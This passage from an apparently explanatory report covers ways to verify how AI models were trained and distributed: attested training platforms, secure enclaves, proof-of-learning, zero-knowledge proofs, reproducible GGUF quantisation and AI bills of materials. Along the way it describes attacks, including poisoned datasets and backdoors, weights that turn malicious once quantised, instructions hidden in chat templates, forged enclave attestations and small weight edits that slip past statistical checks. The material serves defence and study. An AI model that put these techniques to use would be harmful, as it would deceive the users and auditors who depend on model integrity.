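| Re-running | Her own computers and her choice of what to repeat | The repeated parts of the training give the claimed result | A share of the original computing, and access to the data and code |
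| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | The stated procedure, applied to data with a given fingerprint, gives these weights | Enormous amounts of extra computing for the developer |

### A platform that refuses custom code

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training service that writes its own bills of materials. The researchers, from Ghent University and the research institute imec, built it as a proof of concept. A training job goes through these steps:

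1. The engineer submits a dataset, a model and settings, such as the number of passes over the data. She can't submit a script or log in to the machine.
2. A scheduler gives the job to a worker, which runs a fixed training program inside an isolated container and records the software environment.
3. When training ends, the worker computes a SHA-256 hash of every artefact, including the dataset, the starting model, the trained model and the logs.
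4. It writes the hashes into an in-toto record and signs it.
5. It generates a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format that refers to this record, signs the bill as well, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

Anyone with the bill of materials can ask the platform to check its signature and the in-toto record behind it. They can also upload a model file, and the platform will compare its hash with the recorded hash. If the checks succeed and they trust the platform, they can conclude that it trained this model from the recorded inputs.

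The design depends on the service refusing custom code. If an engineer's own script could run on the worker, it could falsify the record before the worker signed it, much as the attacker's code at TanStack took over an identity that belonged to the release workflow. Refusing custom code severely limits the service, which currently offers only classification and regression on tables and images, using TensorFlow. The insurer couldn't fine-tune its assistant there. Vandendriessche and colleagues would have to vet and add each new type of training themselves.

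Their threat evaluation covers ways an attacker might cheat. An engineer could hide code in the model file she uploads, so the platform loads files in a restricted mode inside the container. Altering a finished model or bill makes a hash or signature check fail. But an attacker who broke out of the container could still corrupt the training, and one who stole the signing key could forge bills. The platform signs all its bills with one key and doesn't raise an alert when an account behaves suspiciously. A dataset with poisoned examples passes every check if it is in the right format.

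The platform's operator could also lie. Vandendriessche and colleagues treat the platform as a neutral observer and suggest that a government consumer-protection agency might back it. This seems sensible, but the method still depends on finding an institution that both developers and users trust.

The record-keeping takes very little time. Generating the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing a model of several hundred gigabytes would take longer, but the time would still be trivial compared with training.

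### Hardware that signs for the run

A trusted execution environment lets a verifier trust the chip maker instead of the operator. The processor sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, whose memory no other program, including the operating system, can read or change. It hashes the software that starts in the enclave. That software can add data, such as the hash of a model it has just trained, and the hardware signs this data together with the software's hash, using a key that the chip maker vouches for. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the software's hash with the one she expects.

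Engineers can run their own scripts because the signed statement identifies whatever code ran. But the hash of an unfamiliar training script doesn't reveal what the script does, so the verifier, or someone she trusts, still has to read it.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies hardware attestation to training inside Intel's SGX enclaves. It reads the dataset into the enclave, hashes it, trains the model, hashes the weights and has the hardware sign one statement that covers the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the resulting model. A separate enclave can sign a statement about the model's accuracy on a test set. Both statements contain the model's hash, so a buyer can combine them to learn that a model trained on a certain dataset reached a certain score, without seeing the dataset or the weights.

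Large language models don't fit this design, since their training data exceeds the protected memory. The training program reads examples in random order from an ordinary disk, where an attacker could alter them between one reading and the next. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, solve this by hashing each example as the program reads it and adding the result to a running fingerprint. The order of the examples doesn't affect the fingerprint, and it is designed to make it hard to find different examples that produce the same one. Their system also covers NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor, which can sign a statement about its own configuration. They used a protocol-checking program to confirm that the protocol is secure under their assumptions about the attacker.

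*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links the stages of a model's life through a chain of signed records. The system, a prototype from Intel's research labs, runs each stage inside Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and signs a record of the stage's inputs and outputs. Each record contains the hash of the records before it, and an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log, stores them all. A verifier can follow the chain back and detect that a stage is missing or out of order, for example because a contractor skipped part of the training to save money.

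AICert, from the startup Mithril Security, instead relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a component that most servers have and that stores hashes of the software loaded when the machine starts (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). AICert adds hashes of the training inputs and the final weights, and the module signs all of them. The module records what started on a machine but doesn't isolate the training from the machine's other software. AICert uses a virtual module on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so its users presumably have to trust Microsoft as well.

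| System | Hardware | What its developers tested | Reported overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laminator | Intel SGX, without a graphics processor | Training six small models, the largest with 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.32 per cent |
| Atlas | Intel TDX | Fine-tuning a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results | Under 8 per cent, described as preliminary |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues' system | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Common operations on large language models | Under 11 per cent |
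| AICert | Virtual module on Azure | Fine-tuning only | No figure in the 2024 announcements |

These percentages measure different things. Laminator's is the overhead of hashing and signing for a program that already runs inside an enclave, and it excludes the overhead of the enclave itself. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a separate study that put the enclave's overhead below 10 per cent for models such as Llama 2. Laminator's percentage is also low because its training was slow. Its image model, with 9.2 million parameters, took more than five hours to make ten passes over about 12,000 small pictures, so 1.2 seconds of hashing and signing added very little to the total.

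None of these tests covers a frontier model trained across thousands of processors. Spoczynski and colleagues list training across several protected machines and better coverage of graphics processors as future work. No outside party had yet audited AICert.

### Stealing the signing key

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the newest protected environments from Intel and AMD. The attacker puts a small device between the processor and a memory chip and records the data passing between them, according to SecurityWeek. The equipment costs under $1,000, and the attacker can extract secret keys from the recordings, including in some cases the keys that sign attestations (The Hacker News, 2025).

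For anyone verifying training, losing a signing key is much worse than losing confidentiality, because whoever has the key can sign a statement about a training run that never took place. The researchers did something similar, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical contents, and it verified at Intel's highest level of trust. They also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors, so AI software could run unprotected and still seem protected. Both parts of the combination that Chantasantitam and colleagues use, Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's H100, are therefore vulnerable to this attack.

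The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from their products' threat models, and according to the forum post, Intel can't fix its memory encryption with a processor update. Atlas and Chantasantitam's system also exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

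This exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and worries about remote hackers, but much harder to accept for a regulator checking whether a company has told the truth about its own training. A company that owns its servers can open the case and already controls the operating system, so it meets both conditions of the attack. The regulator could require training to take place in someone else's data centre, but would then have to trust that data centre's staff. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked key would undermine their attestations, but they leave the problem to the chip makers.

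### Repeating part of the training

A verifier who distrusts platforms and chip makers can repeat some of the training herself. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally so that developers could prove they had trained a model rather than stolen it. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which data she used between checkpoints. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

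Repeating everything would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier takes a sample. Suppose the developer divides the run into 1,000 segments and forges 10 of them, and the verifier repeats 100 segments at random. She misses the forgery only if all 10 forged segments are among the 900 she leaves out. The probability of that is

*900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35*

so she catches at least one forged segment about 65 per cent of the time, for a tenth of the original computing. To reach 95 per cent, she would have to repeat about 260 segments. If the developer forges only one segment, a sample of 100 will find it one time in ten, and 95 per cent certainty requires 950 segments.

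Sampling therefore works well if the developer invented much of the run, but it is likely to miss a single instance of cheating. A backdoor may need very little cheating, since a few hundred documents were enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Later clean training may weaken a backdoor from an early segment, so a careful verifier would always repeat the last few segments and sample from the rest. The developer also has to keep every checkpoint, and a thousand checkpoints of a model with 13 billion parameters take up 26 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

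All this assumes that the verifier can recognise a forged segment, but an honest repetition also gives slightly different weights because of rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips differ in how they split long sums among their circuits, so their results round differently.

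Proof-of-learning deals with this by accepting any result that is close enough. An attacker can exploit that tolerance by constructing false checkpoints that fall within it, without doing the training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) describes such attacks, and Duddu and colleagues cite it in calling the method easy to evade.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a "proof of training data", which adds tests that don't depend on close agreement between weights. The developer has to commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights, which makes it harder to work backwards from a finished model to a convincing false history. The verifier also uses the fact that a model predicts an example unusually well for a short time after being trained on it. The verifier can run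 each checkpoint on the data that the developer claims to have just used and look for this effect. If it is missing, the developer probably used other data. This check takes far less computation than repeating the training, and small rounding differences don't affect it.

Choi and colleagues' methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then. But the memorisation test can only examine data on the developer's list, so it would miss a few hundred poisoned documents that she secretly added. To detect them, the verifier would have to repeat the right segment of training and notice a small discrepancy, which the tolerance might hide.

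Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) eliminated the tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer trains with more digits than the final model needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the differences between chips. A few numbers fall so close to a rounding boundary that one chip would round them up and another down. The developer records which way her chip rounded these numbers, and the auditor's chip rounds them the same way. With this method, three different NVIDIA processors produced identical weights when they trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

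Exact agreement also lets a judge settle disputes with little computation. The scheme is "optimistic" because the developer's result stands unless an auditor objects. Both sides keep hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint where the hashes disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and the judge repeats only the segment of training that led to that checkpoint. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run to detect a problem. One honest auditor is enough, but for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, it isn't clear who would pay for the audit.

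Repeating the training also requires the data, code and checkpoints, which commercial developers guard closely. A government inspector might get them under a confidentiality agreement, but an insurer's engineer almost certainly wouldn't.

### Proof without seeing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer keep the data and weights secret. The developer publishes a commitment to each, a short value that, like a hash, fixes the content without revealing it, and then computes a proof that running a stated training procedure on the committed data produces the committed weights. The verifier needs only the commitments and the proof. The verifier doesn't have to trust a platform, a chip maker or an auditor, and there is no signing key to steal.

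The difficulty is how much computation the proof requires. The software must express every training operation as equations, and some common steps in neural networks fit that form poorly. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, in which training and proof together took 72 seconds for a single pass over about 262,000 records.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) presented a way for a developer to prove how a model was trained. They tested it on VGG-11, an image network with about 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, however long the training lasted, but the developer's computer needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step, which used 16 images.

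Laminator tested a network of the same type and nearly the same size, which allows a rough comparison. Ten passes over Laminator's 11,852 pictures, at 16 pictures a step, would take about 7,400 steps. At 15 minutes a step, the proofs would take 77 days. Laminator trained its network in about five hours and hashed and signed the result in a little over a second. The machines differed and later proof systems may well be faster, but a gap this large explains why most practical proposals rely on special hardware despite its weaknesses.

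Fine-tuning is easier to prove. In LoRA, a common method, the engineer trains only a small adapter, so the proof has far fewer changes to account for. *zkLoRA* (Liao et al., 2025) reports such proofs for Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, though that number includes the frozen base model, and the adapter is a small fraction of it. Such a proof could eventually let the insurer show a regulator how it had adapted its assistant without exposing customers' questions. It wouldn't show how the original developer trained the base model, and no demonstration comes close to proving the training of a frontier model from scratch.

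### A verified run on poisoned data

Suppose the insurer's data vendor adds a few hundred poisoned examples to the file of questions and answers before delivering it, and the engineer fine-tunes the model on that file. AIBoMGen's bill, if the platform supported her model, would list the file with its correct hash. An enclave would sign an accurate statement about it. An auditor who repeated the run exactly would get the same weights, including the backdoor, and a zero-knowledge proof would verify. All of these methods would confirm that she trained on the file, but none would detect the poisoning, because they only establish how the output relates to the inputs.

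Some developers of these tools claim more. Aguirre and Millet write that with AICert a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but they also list the inability to detect poisoned models and datasets as a limitation. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet suggests that developers can use it to prove they trained on no copyrighted or biased data. A matching hash proves only that the developer used a particular file. Someone still has to read the file to learn whether it contains copyrighted text, and AICert can't do that.

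*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) proposes signed bills of materials for AI systems and lists poisoning among the problems it addresses. A signature on a dataset exposes only changes made after signing, so this scheme wouldn't catch the insurer's vendor. The paper notes that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean secure, since the result depends on honest dataset providers and signers.

The same limit applies to the training code. An attestation can show that a developer ran a program for differentially private training, which restricts how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. It can't show that the program implements the method correctly, as Duddu and colleagues explain.

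Verification helps when someone has judged the inputs separately. Laminator lets a trusted organisation examine a dataset once and sign its hash, and anyone who later sees that hash in a training record knows that the model was trained on the approved version. The insurer could pay somebody to read every line of a dataset of a few thousand questions and answers, but nobody can read all of a web-scale collection.

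The engineer's signed record also doesn't cover how her base model was trained. It starts with the downloaded weights as an input, and a backdoor planted by their developer could survive her honest fine-tuning. Atlas could extend the record back to the original training, but only if the developer had run that training under Atlas or a compatible system.

If someone discovers after training that a dataset was poisoned, the attestations for it also have to be withdrawn. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the procedure to future work.

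## Do signatures and provenance reach the file that users run?

Signatures and provenance usually don't reach the file that users run. A developer's signature covers the full-precision weights she released, but many people run a copy that someone else has quantised, fine-tuned or merged with other models. The signature isn't valid for that copy because its bytes are different. Users can avoid the problem by verifying the original weights and quantising them themselves. If they download a ready-made GGUF copy instead, they need another way to find out whether it came from the signed weights.

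### Why the quantiser's signature is not enough

The person who quantised the model could sign the quantised copy, and OMS already allows this. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantiser could also sign a copy he had tampered with. The quantiser is usually not the developer, so nothing connects his signature to the developer's.

Somebody has to repeat the quantisation to confirm that the file came from the signed weights. If an independent party does this and gets a file with the same hash, users no longer have to trust the quantiser. This would be equivalent to a reproducible build, a practice that Debian, a Linux operating system maintained by volunteers, has taken furthest.

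In November 2023, independent parties could reproduce 95.2 per cent of the packages in one Debian release for the most common type of processor, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025). At that time, none of the largest Linux distributions refused packages that could not be reproduced. In May 2026, Debian began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce, and updates that make an existing package irreproducible, from the version being prepared for release, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98 per cent of the packages in that version had already been reproduced.

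The checks work because each official Debian build saves a file that records its environment, and a separate service rebuilds the package from that record. Debian designed these files in 2014, and *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) likens them to bills of materials. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, has demonstrated a tool that requests a signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it lets a Debian computer install a package.

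Debian developers first met to discuss reproducible builds in 2013 and took about 13 years to enforce them, even with one release team that could impose the requirement. Much AI software comes from PyPI instead, and Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that Python packaging still has no defined way to make builds reproducible.

### None of 198 files

Liu and Tsai measured how many popular GGUF files could pass a check like Debian's. They defined the Independent Verifiability Rate, or IVR:

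*IVR = files that a third party can rebuild bit for bit ÷ files examined*

In August 2026 they took the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads in the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each, preferably in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M, and read only its header. A file counted as verifiable if a third party could obtain four things:

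- the full-precision weights;
- the version of the program that quantised them;
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text;
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings that went into building the quantising program.

None of the 198 met all four conditions, which was almost inevitable because GGUF has no standard field for the program's version or its build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, where publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release the publisher had used, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant build setting.

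The weights and calibration files were much easier to find. For 148 of the 198 repositories, only the record of the version and environment was missing. That count is generous because it accepts weights from the declared base model, which for a fine-tuned model are the parent's weights rather than its own. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself has to contain a full-precision file.

### Rebuilding eight of the files

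The zero therefore reflects what publishers record, not whether the files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tested reproducibility on four repositories published by bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository contained the full-precision file and the calibration file, and its model card named the llama.cpp release. They tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each repository, eight in all, and compared the weights with those of the published files.

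| Files | Rebuilt from the card's information alone | Rebuilt on x86 with the missing settings | Rebuilt on Arm with the missing settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| All files | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

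(x86 is the processor family in most PCs and servers. Recent Apple computers use Arm.)

The cards omitted two settings. One was the recipe, which states the precision of each tensor, or block of weights. The publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe suggested by a label such as Q4_K_M. Anyone rebuilding the file can copy these choices from the published file's header. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai tried all 23 formats the publisher offered. They reproduced none from the labels alone and all 23 on x86 from the recipes.

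The other setting controls how the program rounds. To calculate *a × b + c*, a processor can round after multiplying and again after adding, or fuse the two steps and round only once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A fused calculation subtracts 5.60 from the exact product, 5.6088, and gives 0.0088. The quantising program tries many scales for each small group of weights and keeps the one with the least error, so a tiny rounding difference can change its choice and the numbers it stores.

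With the newer llama.cpp release, the rebuilders needed only the recipe on x86, where builds do not fuse by default. On Arm, they also had to turn fusing off. Two 8-bit files still failed on Arm because each differed in one tensor, where the program had stored blocks of zeros with different codes for the same values.

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the 4-bit Qwen2.5 file with any of the six configurations they tried, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. The file's publisher had used an older release, which adapts itself to the exact processor it is built on. Age also causes trouble for ordinary software. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a study of an app store for open-source Android software, found that the main difficulty with older apps was getting them to build at all.

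Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate a calibration file, using the same sample text and the same release. The values differed from the publisher's by a median of about 0.006 per cent, yet quantising with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Anyone rebuilding the model therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file.

A verifier willing to guess the build environment could reproduce at least three of the 198 files, the three 4-bit Qwen3.5 ones. Nobody has measured how many files in the whole sample can be reproduced, and results from one unusually open publisher are weak evidence about the other 60.

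### What an exact match costs

Cesarano and Monperrus counted quantisation among the steps that anyone can check by repeating them. Liu and Tsai found that this holds on a single computer, where the same program produced the same file in every run. The default builds produced different files on an Arm computer than on an x86 computer in three of the four formats tested. With fusing switched off, the two computers produced identical files in each of the four formats.

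The setting seems to reduce quality very little. Liu and Tsai compared two 4-bit copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The copy made without fusing had a perplexity of 10.750, which is 0.06 per cent worse than the default's 10.744. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one model, one format and one collection of text. A proposal to make the setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

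Without an exact match, a verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate, as with proof-of-learning. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering could pass as an honest difference. If a verifier doesn't know which of several environments produced a file, someone could change almost 0.2 per cent of the weights by one rounding step each without exceeding the tolerance. In their model of 1.5 billion parameters, that is about two million randomly scattered changes.

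Attackers gain little from random changes but can gain more from chosen ones. Liu and Tsai made small edits to the numbers that represent a single word and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and all their statistical checks missed the edits. Comparing hashes would have caught every edit if honest rebuilds always produced the same file.

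### What the quantiser has to sign

Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy. For GGUF files it would have to contain:

- the hash of the full-precision weights, which links the copy to the file the developer signed;
- the recipe for each tensor;
- the hash of the exact calibration file;
- the llama.cpp release, the processor type and the rounding setting;
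- the tokenizer, chat template and other settings, since attackers have hidden instructions in templates.

Independent rebuilders would rebuild the file and publish signed results in a public log, which users would check instead of rebuilding the file themselves. Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would take less compute, but a sample easily misses a few altered weights, just as it easily misses a few forged segments of training.

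Most of the technology exists. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs and confirms that the files it makes can be rebuilt exactly on different machines. SLSA provenance has general fields that could hold the calibration file and build settings, but SLSA doesn't require anyone to use them for this. A draft standard for attesting AI models records a hash of the quantising program. The hash identifies the program, but someone with a different computer can't use it to build an equivalent one.

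The links have another gap, because the quantiser often converts the developer's weights to another full-precision file first, and the manifest would name that file. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one repository and got exactly the published file, so the chain can probably include this step, but they didn't test it elsewhere. Their findings cover only llama.cpp on CPUs, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Other quantising methods run on GPUs and may not give repeatable results. For those, Liu and Tsai suggest trusted execution environments, which have the weaknesses that TEE.fail exposed.

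A successful rebuild can also reproduce an attack. *Mind the Gap* describes how someone can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision and maliciously once a user quantises them to GGUF. Quantising replaces each weight with a nearby value, so an attacker can choose weights whose rounded versions act differently. If a dishonest developer signed such weights, an honest quantiser would produce the harmful copy and every rebuilder would confirm it. Liu and Tsai ran the attack's published code on a small model and did not get it to work, so the attack may be hard to carry out. A company can partly protect itself by testing the quantised copy as well as the original. A quantiser could also choose a harmful calibration file, and rebuilders would confirm the resulting copy too.

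### Models with no recorded parent

A rebuilder could check some merges in the same way, because common merging tools combine the parent models' weights by a fixed formula. Fine-tuning is harder to check because ordinary training runs don't repeat exactly. For most fine-tuned and merged models, users have to rely on what the uploader wrote about the parent models.

Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies the entry. In an earlier study cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), Horwitz and colleagues found that over 60 per cent of the hub's models had no documented parent. They had to inspect the largest groups of related models by hand to fill in missing entries.

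The text of a model card sometimes names the base model when the field for it is empty. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that lists the models a card mentions, in order. It found the correct base model for 54.3 per cent of 2,055 derived models, and the correct one was almost always first on the list. A method that learned from the network of links between models ranked the correct parent first 44 per cent of the time. But the benchmark includes only models whose parent is on record. Models with no record are probably harder to trace, and an uploader who wants to conceal a parent will not mention it in the card.

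Merging complicates the record further because a merged model can have several parents, each with its own parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that methods for reconstructing family trees become unreliable when people merge models.

### Inferring the parent from the model

Researchers have also tried to use a model's own answers or weights to identify its parent. Both approaches rely on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly.

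*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. The test needs only the models' answers, so it also works on models offered as online services. It sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both predict the same next token. Because any two language models will sometimes agree by chance, it also compares the suspect with unrelated control models. The test names a parent only if that model agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

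Suppose the suspect model gives the same token as a possible parent on 50 per cent of 3,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control on 40 per cent. The uncertainty in that ten-point gap is about 1.3 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the suspect had matched the possible parent on only 41 per cent, the test would have been inconclusive.

On two collections with over 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parent–child pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it named were correct. Up to one match in ten was wrong, so the test alone is not enough evidence for a lawsuit. When the researchers checked a single suspected parent instead of searching for any parent, nearly all the matches were correct.

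The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four random controls, fewer than 10 per cent of the family relationships it reported in the more varied collection were correct. Two medical models may agree often because they learned from similar texts, and if the controls are all general models, the test will wrongly count that agreement as evidence of a family relationship. More prompts help to find weaker relationships, but they also flag more unrelated models that happen to be similar. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's real parent. All the tested models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to evade detection.

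Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a model's weights with stored samples from 37 base models. It reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model of about 15 gigabytes, always at the same positions. A quantised copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity with its original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

They tested the tool on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, and it named the right one each time. It also reported no relationship in any of 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These samples are small, so the true error rates could still be well above zero. Even if all 107 comparisons were independent, a tool with a false-positive rate of nearly 3 per cent would make no errors in them about one time in twenty. The 13 successes are compatible with the tool missing the right parent around 20 per cent of the time.

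The tool also has known limits. It found no match for a model whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. It placed a merge of closely related models in the right family but didn't recognise it as a merge. It cannot detect distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers, because the two models share no weights. An attacker can defeat most of the comparisons by rearranging the weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that the tool can stop a determined attacker.

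Bin Adil and Aamir built the tool partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group published a statistical comparison suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. One pattern in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat the calculation. With a public tool, anyone can repeat the comparison, though they describe a match only as "statistically consistent" with descent.

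These tests are better suited to licence disputes and tracing flaws than to detecting tampering. They are designed to recognise a model after someone has changed it, so a backdoored copy of a genuine model would probably still match its parent. But if researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular base model, a company could use such a test to look for models derived from that base model in its own systems. At the rates Nikolić and colleagues reported, the test would miss one or two affected models in every ten.

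## What goes into a bill of materials for an AI system?

A company that learns of a backdoor in a popular base model can look up which of its products use that model, rather than test everything it runs, if someone recorded each model's ancestry when it was built. A bill of materials is the natural place for that record. Government agencies now publish one list of what a bill of materials should contain for software in general and another for AI systems.

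### An ordinary entry

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on 29 July 2026. This voluntary guidance sets out the minimum that any SBOM should contain. Eight of its fields describe a component. The insurer's engineer might fill them in for her inference engine as follows (the version number and hash are invented).

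| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Producer | vLLM project |
| Name | vLLM |
| Version | 0.12.1 |
| Identifier | `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.12.1` |
| Hash value | 4be1… |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Dependency relationship | Part of Policy Assistant 2.3; includes PyTorch and other packages |

The identifier is the most useful field when someone finds a flaw, because names are ambiguous but a program can look up the identifier in a vulnerability database.

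Nine more fields describe the bill itself: its author, signature, version and date, the names and versions of its format and the tool used to make it, and the stage at which the author generated it. The stage matters because a tool that reads source code before a build can produce a different list from one that examines the finished package.

This list replaces one from July 2021, and ten of its 17 fields are new, including the hash, the licence and the signature. The bigger change is that authors should now list every component at every depth, so a customer who doesn't find a vulnerable package in the bill should be able to conclude that the product doesn't contain it. An author could follow the 2021 list, which asked only for top-level dependencies, and still omit a copy of Log4j inside another package.

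CISA also replaced "supplier" with "producer", meaning whoever made the component. The old term had caused confusion about whether distributors counted. Authors who leave a field empty should now state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it, a distinction the old list didn't make.

The update treats AI systems as software but adds no fields for them, and some of its definitions fit models badly. Authors may leave out files that aren't code. The hash is for an "executable" file, and a component's dependencies are only the components it needs to run. An author who read these definitions strictly could omit the insurer's training examples and base model, because the fine-tuned weights run without them.

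### What the G7 list adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries work with the European Commission, had already published a list for AI systems on 12 May 2026. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* develops the outline in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new elements come on top of the general ones, so the insurer still has to list vLLM and its dependencies in the ordinary way. This list is voluntary too. It groups 50 elements into seven clusters:

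- Metadata describes the bill itself. Nine of its ten elements match CISA's, and the tenth records how components relate to each other.
- System-level properties describe the assistant as a whole, including its components, its intended use and what happens to customers' data. They also cover the flow of data between the parts and to any outside service.
- The models cluster covers each model's producer, version, hash, licence, architecture, training methods, known weaknesses and lineage, meaning the models it descends from. A model can have several producers, such as the developer who trained it and the company that fine-tuned it.
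- Dataset properties cover data from any point in a model's life, including data for testing. The main elements are the dataset's origin, the methods of collecting and labelling it, its hash and licence, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material.
- Infrastructure covers the software needed to run the system and, if one exists, a link to a bill of materials for the hardware.
- Security properties include protective measures such as access controls and filters against malicious prompts, any certifications, and a link to known vulnerabilities.
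- Key performance indicators include measures of robustness against manipulation, and operating figures such as uptime and response time.

The last cluster fits an ingredients list least well because it includes response times, which vary from hour to hour. Lineage is the most valuable addition for tracing models. The G7 definition of a relationship between components includes one being "largely derived" from another, as a fine-tuned model is from its base.

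However, the elements are loosely defined. An author can include lineage among other details in a general description of the model, and can give just a link to a web page for training methods. Programs can't search such entries reliably. The suggested hash of "the dataset file" works for the insurer's purchased questions and answers, but not for a list of web addresses, because the images at those addresses can change. No element is specifically for quantisation or for the chat template, where the attackers in November 2026 hid their instructions.

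The working group also considered including the system's level of autonomy, or how far it makes decisions by itself. The agencies recognised that this would help a company judge how much damage a compromised system could do, especially if the system is an agent. They left it out because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises companies to watch how autonomy is treated as they deploy more agents.

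The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also warns that a bill of materials is not enough by itself. Companies have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, which SBOM users had not managed to do when Log4Shell emerged in 2021.

### Two formats

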